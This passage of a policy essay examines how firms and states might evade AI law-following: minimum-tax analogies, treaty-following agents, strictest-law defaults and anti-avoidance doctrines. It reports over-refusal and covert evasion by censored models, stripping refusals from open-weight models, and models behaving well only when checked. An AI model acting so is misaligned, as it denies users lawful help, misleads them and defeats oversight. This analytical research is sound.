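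Perplexity's project comes closest to removing law-following, because Chinese law requires developers to keep such answers out of their models. Many people will approve of that change, but the same method works on any law, so a firm that dislikes State A's lending rules could use it. The first two studies tested refusals of plainly harmful requests, whereas a law-following agent has to work out whether an order is illegal. Its obedience to the law might therefore be spread more widely through the model and be harder to erase. But an owner would not need to erase it precisely, because a model that never refuses anything would serve just as well.

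A firm with a stripped model can run an AI henchman without jurisdiction shopping. It still risks the law's ordinary penalties, and it may still depend on others, since a cloud company could close its account. Export controls also slow the developers that publish these models, though perhaps not for long. A headline on NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) describes Meituan, a Chinese food delivery company, as running a very large open model without foreign chips.

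### The cost of relying on a few firms

Concentration can keep a principal from escaping the rules, but it also lets a few companies and one or two governments write those rules for everyone. The bakery in Lyon that lost Fable in June had no say in the Commerce Department's letter or OpenAI's usage policies. Americans had little say either. At a hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler told the same hearing that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the president's voluntary review process for new models.

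Both companies have objected to working this way. Anthropic wants Congress to write a clear procedure for blocking unsafe models, one that applies equally to every frontier developer. OpenAI said that limiting a release at the government's request "should not become the long-term default". A statute would at least give American voters a say through Congress, but the bakery would still have no say.

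The danger is greater if the government itself wants to break the law, the case in which O'Keefe and colleagues argue most strongly for law-following AI. A would-be dictator would have to pressure every provider if there were many independent ones, but would have few refusals to overcome if there were only three or four, all under one government's export powers. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic held out against that kind of pressure, but it needed a court's help, and its owners might have decided differently.

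Using this power also gives other countries a reason to escape it. Critics quoted by NDTV Profit said the shutdown gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. A European bank that lost its AI overnight in June has good reason to keep an open-weight model as a backup. If enough firms do the same, a provider's refusal will stop fewer of them, and the law-following that providers build into their models will matter less for those that have switched.

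## Common rules among states

Extraterritorial laws and controls on AI providers work best for large states, and they bind many people who had no vote on them. States can also agree to adopt a common minimum rule. Firms could still choose among the states in the agreement, but none of those states could attract them by going below the minimum.

An agreement among states has to take away what a state would gain by breaking it. In the earlier example of two states, a state gained by dropping its rule on human review while the other kept it, and a signed promise alone would not change that. The global minimum tax on company profits reduces the gain from low taxes by letting other states collect the difference when a state taxes below the minimum.

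### How the minimum tax works

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed, in talks run by the OECD, that large multinational groups should pay tax of at least 15% in each country where they operate. The rules apply to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. By August 2026 more than 60 countries had put them into law, according to GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026).

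Suppose a German group has a subsidiary that earns $100 million in a low-tax state and pays 5% there. The rules exempt some profit to reflect real activity, and this exemption will eventually equal 5% of payroll plus 5% of the value of buildings and equipment. If the subsidiary has $20 million of each, $2 million is exempt. Raising the tax on the other $98 million from 5% to the 15% minimum takes another $9.8 million. The low-tax state can collect this first, then the parent company's state. If neither does, the other states where the group operates share the money according to the staff and assets it has in each.

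| Who collects the difference | Low-tax state receives | Germany receives | Other states receive | Group pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no minimum tax) | $5.0m | 0 | 0 | $5.0m |
| The low-tax state | $14.8m | 0 | 0 | $14.8m |
| Germany | $5.0m | $9.8m | 0 | $14.8m |
| Other states | $5.0m | 0 | $9.8m | $14.8m |

With the minimum tax in place, the group pays the same amount whichever state collects the tax. If a low-tax state doesn't collect the $9.8 million, Germany will, so the low-tax state has good reason to raise its own tax even if it never signed the agreement.

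States can still compete above the floor, since a country that taxes profits at 15% remains cheaper than one that taxes them at 25%, and they can also compete through subsidies. Suppose a state taxes a profit of $100 million at 15% and offers the company a $5 million research credit. If the credit simply reduces the tax bill, the company's rate falls to 10% and the top-up takes back the $5 million, ignoring the exemption. But the rules count some credits payable in cash as income. The rate is then 15/105, or 14.3%, the top-up is only $0.75 million, and the company keeps $4.25 million. Ireland refunds 35% of research spending, according to The Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026). Revesz warned that a common standard on one subject may move the competition to another, and the shift to subsidies looks like an example.

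Governments also have to check one another's laws. Until now, each country has judged for itself whether its legislation meets the standard. Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR* (2026) describes the peer reviews that will replace these self-assessments.

### The exception for American groups

According to the law firm Fenwick, the United States supported the minimum tax in concept but never passed laws that matched the model. The country has its own tax on American companies' foreign profits, and Armitage and Perez (2026) put the rate at about 14% in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the minimum tax to American groups.

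In June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt those groups from the second and third steps of collection, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. The 147 countries and jurisdictions in the OECD's negotiating group accepted the exemption in January 2026. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the official reason was that existing US law already taxes domestic and foreign profits adequately. The low-tax state itself may still collect the difference.

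The American tax applies to a company's combined foreign profits, whereas the minimum tax applies to its profits in each country separately. Suppose an American group owned the same subsidiary and earned another $100 million in a country that taxes it at 30%. Its average foreign rate would be 17.5%, so it would probably owe the United States nothing more. If the low-tax state collected no top-up, the group would keep the $9.8 million that a German group would have to pay somewhere, so low taxes can again attract American groups.

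Ireland has not used this freedom. Its finance bill of November 2026 keeps the domestic top-up tax for American groups but exempts them from the others. The exception also makes it matter more where a group's parent company is located. Armitage and Perez think the arrangement "allows and perhaps encourages" companies to locate in the United States.

Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, think the result is still better than abandoning the tax. That seems right, since the minimum tax still applies to everyone else and low-tax states can still collect it from American groups. But a small country that refused to join could hardly have gotten the same terms.

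### What would carry over to AI

A state can collect tax that another state failed to collect, but it cannot as easily carry out safety checks that another state did not require. If State B lets a lender reject applicants without human review, State A could charge the lender the $2 million a year it saves by skipping the review. This would remove the lender's reason for moving to B, but still no human would review the applications of A's residents. For AI, the better equivalent of a top-up tax is for a state to refuse the product until somebody has done the missing checks.

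A tax floor is also a single number, whereas governments would have to agree on much more for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all of the governments it studied address the same four functions in similar terms but differ on nearly everything else, including which models to regulate. Of the 17 jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI, 15 rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea set a numerical threshold on a property of the model itself.

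### Certifying whole states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. It would check whether a state had adopted the agreed minimum standards and could enforce them. Certified states would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to them. As with port inspection, the penalty would be losing access to other countries' markets.

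In one version, to be certified, a state would have to license developers of the most capable models, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Licensed data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms. A developer that moved to another certified state would therefore face much the same rules, and one that moved to an uncertified state would struggle to get chips or sell its products.

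Small states gain the most from acting together. In the earlier example, a state where the lender earned only $1 million a year could not make it pay $2 million for human reviews. If ten such states all refused uncertified AI, the lender would stand to lose $10 million a year, and it would comply. A state too poor to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its firms.

Agreements often fail because each member would rather have someone else punish violators. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading with outsiders would lose its own access. They concede that this version would be harder to launch. It would also be vulnerable if a major market left, since others could then leave too or fall back on weaker terms.

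Which states join first therefore matters a great deal. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the regime and use their trade rules to draw in the rest. But if the United States stayed out, members would have to ban the products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which many of their own firms rely on. They would probably offer an exemption instead, as they did on tax. China could also do without certification for a long time, because it has a large home market and its own open-weight models, though it still wants foreign chips.

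Trager and colleagues point to precedents in aviation and finance. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when the UN's aviation body was founded, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must account for much of the decline. The record of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and lists countries that fall short, is more direct evidence. The share of countries that complied with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022.

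Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Customs officers can stop a chip more easily than they can tell whether a foreign consultant's report came from an uncertified model. A firm in an uncertified state could also sell its AI's work through an office in a certified one, so buyers would have to trace the whole supply chain.

### Agents that follow a treaty

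Maas and Olasunkanmi, in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose building the common rule into the agent. A treaty-following AI carries out its principal's instructions but refuses any act that would breach a particular treaty. The proposal is mainly about agents that governments use, because rival states may each fear that the other's agents will cheat. O'Keefe's earlier essay *Law-Following AI 3* makes a similar argument about two companies that want to share profits and avoid racing each other to build powerful AI. Neither company would sign an agreement to do so if the other's AI might secretly move the profits out of reach.

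The treaty could look like any other or be much longer, since an agent can read thousands of pages before it acts. States could write separate rules for particular military bases or data centres and deal with likely loopholes in advance. Before acting, the agent would identify the clauses that might apply, compare possible readings and consult any rulings on them. It would refuse if the risk of a breach was higher than the treaty allowed.

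By default, an AI agent following a treaty would interpret it under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, which bases interpretation on the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and on the treaty's purpose. Under the convention, how the parties have since applied the treaty also matters, and a government could try to falsify that record. A Russian network called Pravda has published up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence chatbots, and tests found that leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest limiting agents to an authenticated record. The parties could also write their own rules of interpretation and set up a tribunal, which could rule on hypothetical cases before any agent encountered them.

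Each party would then need evidence that the others' agents were treaty-following. Inspectors could check that a model running in a data centre had the same parameters as the approved version. Agents could also connect regularly to a certified server that audited a sample of their legal judgments. These checks would miss agents in a hidden data centre, although Maas and Olasunkanmi think many states would struggle to hide one.

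A model might also behave well only while someone is checking, or give reasons that do not match how it decided. In experiments by the law professors Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, models correctly described how lawyers identify customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. But they then relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit groups. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider today's agents too unreliable for the job and write about more capable ones that they expect fairly soon.

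If an agent broke the treaty anyway, its state might deny responsibility. The international rules on state responsibility were written with human officials in mind, and the official commentary describes an act of state as involving some act or omission by a human being. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that a state that instructs an agent and supplies its computing power controls it closely enough to be responsible for what it does. They propose confirming this in the treaty, partly because an agent might otherwise reason that treaties bind only states and so do not bind it.

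### What a treaty would do about relocation

In a discussion under *Law-Following AI 3*, a reader asked whose law an AI should follow. O'Keefe replied that jurisdiction and choice of law were policy problems that had to be solved, that he did not think anyone was close to solving them, and that regulatory arbitrage was a risk. A treaty could settle jurisdiction and choice of law among the states that signed it.

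Firms cannot sign treaties, but Maas and Olasunkanmi note that the states that do could promise to require private businesses' agents to follow them too. Suppose States A and B sign a treaty requiring a human to review every rejected loan application, and a lender in A then moves its software to B. A law-following agent that looked up the local law might find a milder rule there, but a treaty-following agent would apply the same text as before. Moving the server, reincorporating or rewriting the contract would make no difference unless the treaty depended on those facts.

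State C has not signed. An agent built to follow the treaty wherever it ran would still refuse to skip the reviews there, but C would not require lenders to use such an agent. The lender could switch to another agent, unless A banned that agent for loans to A's residents. The lender would have fewer good alternatives if the frontier providers' home states had signed. If those states made every agent follow the treaty even in C, C's residents would be subject to a rule their government had never accepted.

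Developers also replace their models often, and each new version would need the same training and checks. A treaty could require agents that help build their successors to make them treaty-following too. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that this might mean giving agents enough access and authority for a misaligned one to do serious damage. Open-weight models are even harder to keep within the treaty, because anyone with a copy can retrain it at any time, and inspectors may not know that the copy exists.

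### What states have agreed so far

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed that day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. To take effect, the treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council members. A year after it opened, it still appeared to have none.

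The treaty would require little of private firms. It applies in full to public authorities and companies acting for them, but each party may decide how to address risks from other companies. It also exempts national security. Its duties are general, such as protecting human rights and providing remedies. One party could therefore require human review of loan rejections while another did not, and a lender could still choose between them.

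The United States and China have agreed only to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). An incident channel could help the two governments respond when an agent from one country breaks into systems in the other, but it does not set rules for either country's developers. A common rule between the two would matter more than one among most other states, because US and Chinese companies make nearly all the leading models, including the open-weight ones.

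## Following the strictest law, and the problem of repressive states

States have agreed on few common rules for AI, but a developer could get part of the benefit of common rules without a treaty. It could build an agent that acts only when every state with a claim to jurisdiction over the act permits it. This design rule is the strictest-applicable-law default.

### What a principal gains by adding a state

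If States A and B both have a claim, the agent may do only what both permit. If a lender rents a server in permissive State C, the agent may do only what all three states permit. Adding C can't expand what the agent may do, so the lender gains nothing, and it loses a little if C forbids something that A and B allow.

If an AI agent follows only one jurisdiction's law, a firm can swap a strict law for a mild one by moving. Under the strictest-law default, the firm with the Sacramento warehouse could incorporate in Nevada and rent servers in the Gulf, and its agent would still refuse to dismiss staff without a human check, because California would still have a claim to apply its law. To end that claim, the firm would have to employ nobody in California.

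Other people could use the same logic against a principal. In 2005 a Saudi businessman, Khalid bin Mahfouz, won a libel judgment in London against the American writer Rachel Ehrenfeld over a book that had sold 23 copies in England. English libel law favoured claimants far more than American law did. Congress responded in 2010 by barring American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments unless they meet American free speech standards. If an agent that followed the strictest law by default had helped Ehrenfeld write the book, it would have applied English libel law throughout, and Congress could not have changed that by making American law more permissive.

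### The cost of obeying everyone

If each of n states independently forbids an act with probability p, the chance that all of them permit it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that any one state forbids the act | Ten states have a claim | Fifty states | 190 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.08 | Below 0.001 |

These figures are only an illustration, since states copy each other's laws and their prohibitions overlap. If fifty states fell into five groups of ten with identical laws, an act with a 5% chance of being illegal in each group would be legal in all fifty with probability 0.77, not 0.08. Most ordinary office work also belongs in the top row.

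The number of states with a claim depends on the kind of work. Usually only two or three have a claim on a loan decision, but people in every country can read an article or download an app, so many more states may have a claim on those. Following the strictest law therefore restricts lenders only a little but writers a great deal. Human publishers ignore foreign laws that nobody will enforce against them, but a law-following agent would obey those laws too.

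### When one state orders what another forbids

An agent that faces only prohibitions can always obey the law by doing nothing. An employer can comply with California's rule on dismissals, for example, by dismissing nobody. Other laws require action, such as answering a subpoena, paying a tax or reporting a suspicious payment. If one state orders an act and another forbids it, the agent breaks a law whether it acts or refuses.

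Three Chinese banks faced conflicting legal demands in 2019. American prosecutors demanded their account records for a front company suspected of moving more than $100 million for a North Korean bank under sanctions. The banks replied that Chinese law barred them from handing over records held in China unless the request came through the two governments' legal assistance agreement. A federal judge in Washington ordered each bank to pay $50,000 a day until it complied, and an appeals court upheld the orders.

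An AI agent in charge of one bank's archive would have had no lawful choice. A developer could tell agents to do nothing when laws conflict like this, which is simple and usually easier to undo than a disclosure. But this would always favour the state that forbids disclosure over the state that orders it, and a principal could exploit it by keeping its records in a country that bars their export. Its agent would then refuse every foreign subpoena without having to lie. The developer could instead have the agent explain the conflict to a person and wait, leaving the decision to the bank's lawyers, as happens now.

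The choice matters for collective human control because many of the laws that let the public supervise companies order them to do something, such as publish accounts, report incidents or admit inspectors.

### Censorship that binds people abroad

Repressive governments censor mostly by prohibition, so the strictest-law default would spread their censorship to people they do not govern. Hong Kong's 2020 national security law covers offences that foreigners commit abroad, and in 2023 its police offered HK$1 million each for information leading to the arrest of eight activists living overseas. Pakistan punishes insults to the Prophet Muhammad with death, and its 2016 cybercrime law applies to acts abroad that affect people in Pakistan. Pakistan's police cannot arrest a cartoonist in Lyon, but if her AI agent accepted Pakistan's claim of jurisdiction, it would refuse to help her publish a cartoon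 that broke this law.

An agent that followed the strictest law would extend some surveillance laws beyond the states that passed them, but not others. A ban on unapproved encryption is a prohibition, so the agent would refuse to set up encrypted messaging for users anywhere if it thought the banning state had a claim to jurisdiction. An order to report users' messages to the police would clash with privacy laws elsewhere, and an agent that resolved such clashes by doing nothing would not report the messages.

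If AI followed the strictest law by default, any government could stop it from doing something for people everywhere by applying its own law beyond its borders. Most of the burden would fall on people in other countries, who could not vote the law out. States might then compete to extend their prohibitions instead of weakening them.

### What China's rules do to models' answers

China's rules on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require developers to build censorship into their models. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes how the rules work. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release,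 and 238 services registered in 2024. The regulator also audits models, and in 2025 it ran a four-month campaign in which companies tightened their filters. The rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not require a Chinese developer to censor its answers to users in Canada.

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time (about 36% for DeepSeek). The other models refused at most 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. The gap between the two groups was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering.

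ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one released before the rules took effect. This is consistent with the rules causing the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its low refusal rate, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown causation.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested more recent models with English requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They changed only the city names and the word for the government to set the same request in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place.

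| Models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set abroad | Refused when set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developed in China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four developed in the United States | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. The Chinese models refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government. They also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone.

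Earlier research on censorship of Chinese social media found that the authorities often leave such criticism online, so the models seem to block more than the state's own censors do. Confusing criticism with organising does not explain this, because three of the four models correctly labelled plain criticism as not organising anyone 95% of the time when asked only to classify the requests. Liu and colleagues suggest, but could not test, that developers may make models refuse too much because they expect a heavier penalty for letting something through than for blocking it. A law-following agent that refused whenever it was unsure of the law would probably refuse too much in the same way.

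It is less clear how far the restrictions reach users outside China. The 24% refusal rate for requests set abroad suggests that some of them do, but a model can also refuse political requests out of general caution, and the American models' refusals show that Chinese law cannot be the only cause. Restrictions trained into a model's parameters are present in every copy, while a filter on the developer's servers affects only the service run on them. Liu and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two.

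*InfoOps Bench* (2026) gave nineteen models 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that Taiwan is independent in practice. Ten of the models handled these claims much like other political topics. Models from two Chinese developers complied less often, partly because of political censorship.

This also happens outside China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, very often refused questions about political figures when asked in Russian. Politics can also shape a model's answers even when it doesn't refuse. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, and found that how favourably a model described them varied with the region where it was developed.

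### Leaving some laws out

A developer could keep the strictest-law default but have the agent ignore certain laws when it works out what every state permits. Researchers and lawyers have several tests for deciding which laws should count.

The agent could consider only the laws of states with a real connection to the act, such as the state where a party lives or where the harm occurs. It would then not apply Pakistani law to the cartoonist in Lyon merely because Pakistanis could see her work. An exile in London who criticises Hong Kong's government is a harder case, since her citizenship and her subject both connect her to Hong Kong. Without a treaty, the developer would have to decide how much connection is enough, and principals would try to stay just below that level. For example, a lender could reach Ohio borrowers through an independent broker and tell its agent that it did no business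 in Ohio itself.

Limiting the default to core crimes would remove most of the conflicts. Nearly every state forbids murder, theft, fraud and hacking, so obeying all of those laws would restrict an agent little more than obeying one state's version. The developer or a legislature would have to write the list and define each crime by conduct rather than by governments' labels. Russia, for example, put Meta on its official list of terrorists and extremists in 2022. A principal could exploit everything the list left out. California's rule on dismissals carries only a civil penalty, and few people would call skipping a human review of a loan application a core crime. The agent would therefore ignore many of the laws that voters might use to keep people in charge.

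Ranking laws by their democratic origin better fits the original case for law-following AI, because that case rests largely on laws passed by elected legislatures. But someone has to do the ranking, and many countries are only partly democratic. In its 2025 report Freedom House, a Washington organisation that rates countries' political rights, classed Pakistan as "partly free". Elected legislatures have also passed unjust laws, including the racial segregation laws of the American South.

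The ranking would also give principals a reason to move to dictatorships. An agent that gave less weight to a dictatorship's laws would also give less weight to its minimum wage and factory safety rules, although these protect workers there as much as similar rules do elsewhere.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* suggests aligning AI with the human rights in international law, even where a country's own law violates them. The main text would probably be the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, which protects expression, assembly and privacy. More than 170 states have joined it. In 2011 the UN expert committee that monitors the covenant concluded that blasphemy laws are generally incompatible with it. Because governments wrote the covenant, it has a better claim to legitimacy than a list of rights that a company drew up.

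But the covenant leaves a lot open to interpretation. It allows restrictions on speech that are necessary for national security or public order, and governments that censor usually say their restrictions are necessary for those reasons. The committee's views do not bind states. China has signed the covenant without ratifying it, and Saudi Arabia has done neither. Developers can also drop such a commitment. According to *Legal Alignment*, Anthropic's first constitution for Claude included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but the revised version does not.

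A company could also try to invoke human rights to avoid ordinary regulation. American companies have challenged laws requiring them to disclose information as violations of their freedom of speech, and a lender could make the same argument to its agent about a duty to explain loan rejections. The developer could prevent much of this by counting only the rights of individuals, as the covenant does.

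The table compares how an agent would respond to three requests under each version of the default.

| Laws the agent counts | Dismiss Sacramento staff without a human check | Help a cartoonist in Lyon mock a religion | Help an exile in London criticise Hong Kong's government |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that claim to apply | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Only those with a real connection | Refuses | Helps | Uncertain |
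| Only core crimes | Complies | Helps | Helps |
| Only those of democracies | Refuses | Depends on Pakistan's rating | Helps |
| Only those consistent with human rights | Refuses | Helps | Helps |

The human-rights test does best on repressive states, but these cases are easier than many others. Democracies also disagree about rights. France bans Holocaust denial, while the United States protects it as free speech. The UN Human Rights Committee upheld a conviction under the French law in 1996. An agent that combined the human-rights test with the strictest-law default could apply the French ban to Americans whose work reached readers in France. The agent would probably also need a real-connection test.

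### Whether choosing laws undermines the rule of law

One reason to have an AI follow the law is to avoid disputes about ethics, but a test for which laws deserve obedience brings those disputes back. *Legal Alignment* warns that AI systems that choose which laws to follow could make the law more ambiguous, undermine its equal application and eventually erode the rule of law. But it also says that a robustly aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. It leaves harder cases open, such as a tax law that mainly harms a minority with too little political power to change it.

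Courts already refuse to apply some foreign laws. Under Rome II, a European judge may reject a foreign rule that is manifestly incompatible with the public policy of the judge's own country. In 1975, a member of Britain's highest court said that a Nazi decree stripping Jewish emigrants of their nationality and property was so grave an infringement of human rights that English courts should refuse to recognise it as law at all. Few people would say such refusals weaken the rule of law. Judges give their reasons in public, and a higher court or a later legislature can correct them.

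How an AI excludes laws therefore matters as much as whether it excludes any. A short published list of exclusions, fixed before any dispute arises, treats every principal the same way. An AI that decided for itself whether each law was just could be persuaded by any principal with a clever argument, and principals could use other AI systems to produce such arguments.

A published list of countries whose laws an AI could ignore still gives great power to whoever maintains it. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single judge could change how every law-following AI interprets a law, and they suggest randomly chosen panels of judges for such disputes. The list's maintainer would have similar power across many more countries, and no comparable panel exists for the whole world.

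It also matters whether the unjust law orders something or forbids it. An agent can disobey an order to draw up lists of people for deportation by doing nothing. To disobey an unjust prohibition, it has to act, for example by forging papers for a refugee, and its developer would have to trust its judgement much more. A cautious developer could allow agents to refuse gravely unjust orders but not to violate prohibitions on their own judgement. The exile in London does not need her agent to break any law, because British law applies to her and permits her criticism.

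### Users inside a repressive state

An AI's work for a user in Beijing is clearly connected to China, so Chinese content rules apply under the real-connection test. She has no milder law of her own to rely on. A developer could stay out of China, serve her within the censorship rules, or help her break them.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, which keeps them from taking part in censorship but leaves many users there with the domestic models that refused 86% of the requests set in China. Helping users break the law respects their choices, but the police may later read the conversation, and the user would face the punishment.

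If a developer does obey the content rules, the agent should at least tell users that it is withholding something. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models avoided 23% of political requests in Chinese without openly refusing them, against 2% in English. Users who get a vague or false answer may not realise that anything is missing, and so may not look elsewhere. The agent could also refuse only what the law clearly forbids. All the activities in Liu and colleagues' requests were lawful, so an agent that applied Chinese law narrowly might have helped with many of them. But the rules ban content that undermines "social stability", a term broad enough to leave a cautious developer unsure what is forbidden.

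Strict obedience could also make a repressive law more effective than the government has managed to make it. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues notes that people chafe at perfect enforcement even of laws they support, and that automated compliance could give force to rules that officials rarely enforce. People under repressive governments often depend on such gaps in enforcement. If every AI writing assistant refused to help with banned jokes, the government would need fewer police to suppress them.

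Orders to inform on users are more dangerous than bans on speech. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities account information that helped them identify Shi Tao, a journalist who had sent a censorship order to a website abroad. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison. An agent bound by human rights should refuse such a request, but the police could then punish the company's local staff. A developer can reduce this risk by not keeping users' data in the country.

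Some users will be police officers. If one asks an agent to list everyone who signed a petition, the agent may find that local law allows it. Letting the agent ignore unjust laws would not help, because that only gives it more freedom to act. The agent would refuse only if the developer also required it to respect human rights, whatever local law permits. A government could still remove that requirement by retraining an open-weight model.

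## Rules against avoidance, and AI that refuses to help with it

Even if an AI follows the strictest applicable law, its principal can cut ties with a strict state or pretend to. Courts have long had to distinguish real departures from sham ones, mostly in tax cases.

### A company that lasted six days

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned a company, United Mortgage, that held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had handed her the shares, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she formed a Delaware company called Averill on 18 September. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the shares to Averill, and on 24 September Averill dissolved and passed them to her. She sold them for $133,333.33 and declared a capital gain of $76,007.88, on which she owed much less tax. The tax code exempted transfers made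 in a company reorganisation, and these steps matched its definition of one.

She lost in the US Supreme Court in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). The court agreed that people may reduce their taxes or avoid them altogether by lawful means. But it asked whether what she had done "was the thing which the statute intended", and found that Congress had meant the exemption for people reorganising a business. Averill had never done any business and was never meant to. The court accepted that Averill was a valid company but still taxed Gregory as if United Mortgage had paid her a dividend.

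American courts were once more lenient toward tax avoidance. *Equity in the Administration of Federal Taxes* (1935), an article in the Tax Magazine, describes an early case in which the Supreme Court held that a device to avoid tax was "subject to no legal censure" if the taxpayer carried it out through legal forms.

In 2010 Congress wrote the newer approach into the tax code as the economic substance doctrine. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it other than that tax effect. If either condition is not met, the taxpayer loses the tax benefit and owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the tax return did not disclose the transaction.

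The telecoms group Liberty Global tested the doctrine with Project Soy, a scheme that used a gap in the 2017 tax law. Over four days in December 2018, the first three steps created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper. The company used these to shelter the $2.4 billion gain it made in the fourth step, when it sold a Belgian business to its own British parent. It admitted that the first three steps had not meaningfully changed its economic position and had no substantial purpose except tax, but argued that it had complied with the wording of the code. In April 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), and the company lost its claim for a refund of nearly $110 million.

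### Cadbury's subsidiaries in Dublin

European courts give more weight to whether a business has really moved. Cadbury Schweppes, a British drinks and confectionery group, had two subsidiaries in Dublin that raised money and lent it to the rest of the group. Ireland taxed their profits at 10%. Britain taxed parent companies on a foreign subsidiary's profits if the foreign tax was less than three quarters of what Britain would have charged, and it claimed £8.6 million from Cadbury Schweppes on one subsidiary's 1996 profits.

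In *Cadbury Schweppes v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (2006), the European Court of Justice held that Britain could apply its law on controlled foreign companies only to "wholly artificial arrangements" meant to escape British tax. Cadbury's wish to pay less tax did not make the arrangement artificial. According to the court's press release, *United Kingdom Legislation on Controlled Foreign Companies* (2006), there must also be objective signs that the subsidiary is not a real business, such as a lack of premises, staff and equipment.

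The EU later adopted a general rule against corporate tax avoidance in a 2016 directive, under the heading *Measures Against Tax Avoidance*. Member states must ignore an arrangement if one of its main purposes is a tax advantage that defeats the aim of the tax law and it is "not genuine", meaning it lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality. *Article 6 ATAD and 'Non-genuineness' of Arrangements*, in EC Tax Review, notes that it is unclear whether this covers only sham arrangements or real ones too.

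The American and European tests can give different results. Suppose a firm moves its 30-person finance department from Paris to Dublin only to save tax. Under the *Cadbury* reasoning the move is safe, because the department really is in Dublin. An American court that applied both parts of its test literally to a similar move would find no purpose except tax, although it might decide that the doctrine does not apply to an ordinary choice of where to put a department.

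### A second marriage in Berlin

French courts developed *fraude à la loi* (evasion of the law), a doctrine that is not limited to tax. A court applies it when someone deliberately changes a connecting factor to escape a law that would otherwise bind them, even if they lied to no one.

In the leading case, the Princess de Bauffremont changed her nationality so that she could remarry. France had abolished divorce in 1816, and her legal separation from her French husband did not allow her to marry again. She became a citizen of the German duchy of Saxe-Altenburg, where the law treated separated Catholics as divorced, and in 1875 she married a Romanian prince in Berlin. In 1878 France's highest civil court held that she could not rely on her new citizenship or her new marriage against her first husband, because she had changed her nationality only to escape French law.

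In 1985 the same court applied the doctrine to a man who owned real estate in France and wanted to leave his children nothing, which French law forbade. He transferred the property to an American company, which left him with shares instead of real estate, and the law of his American home governed who inherited the shares. Each step was lawful, but the court considered the steps together and applied French law.

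### Rules that don't depend on motive

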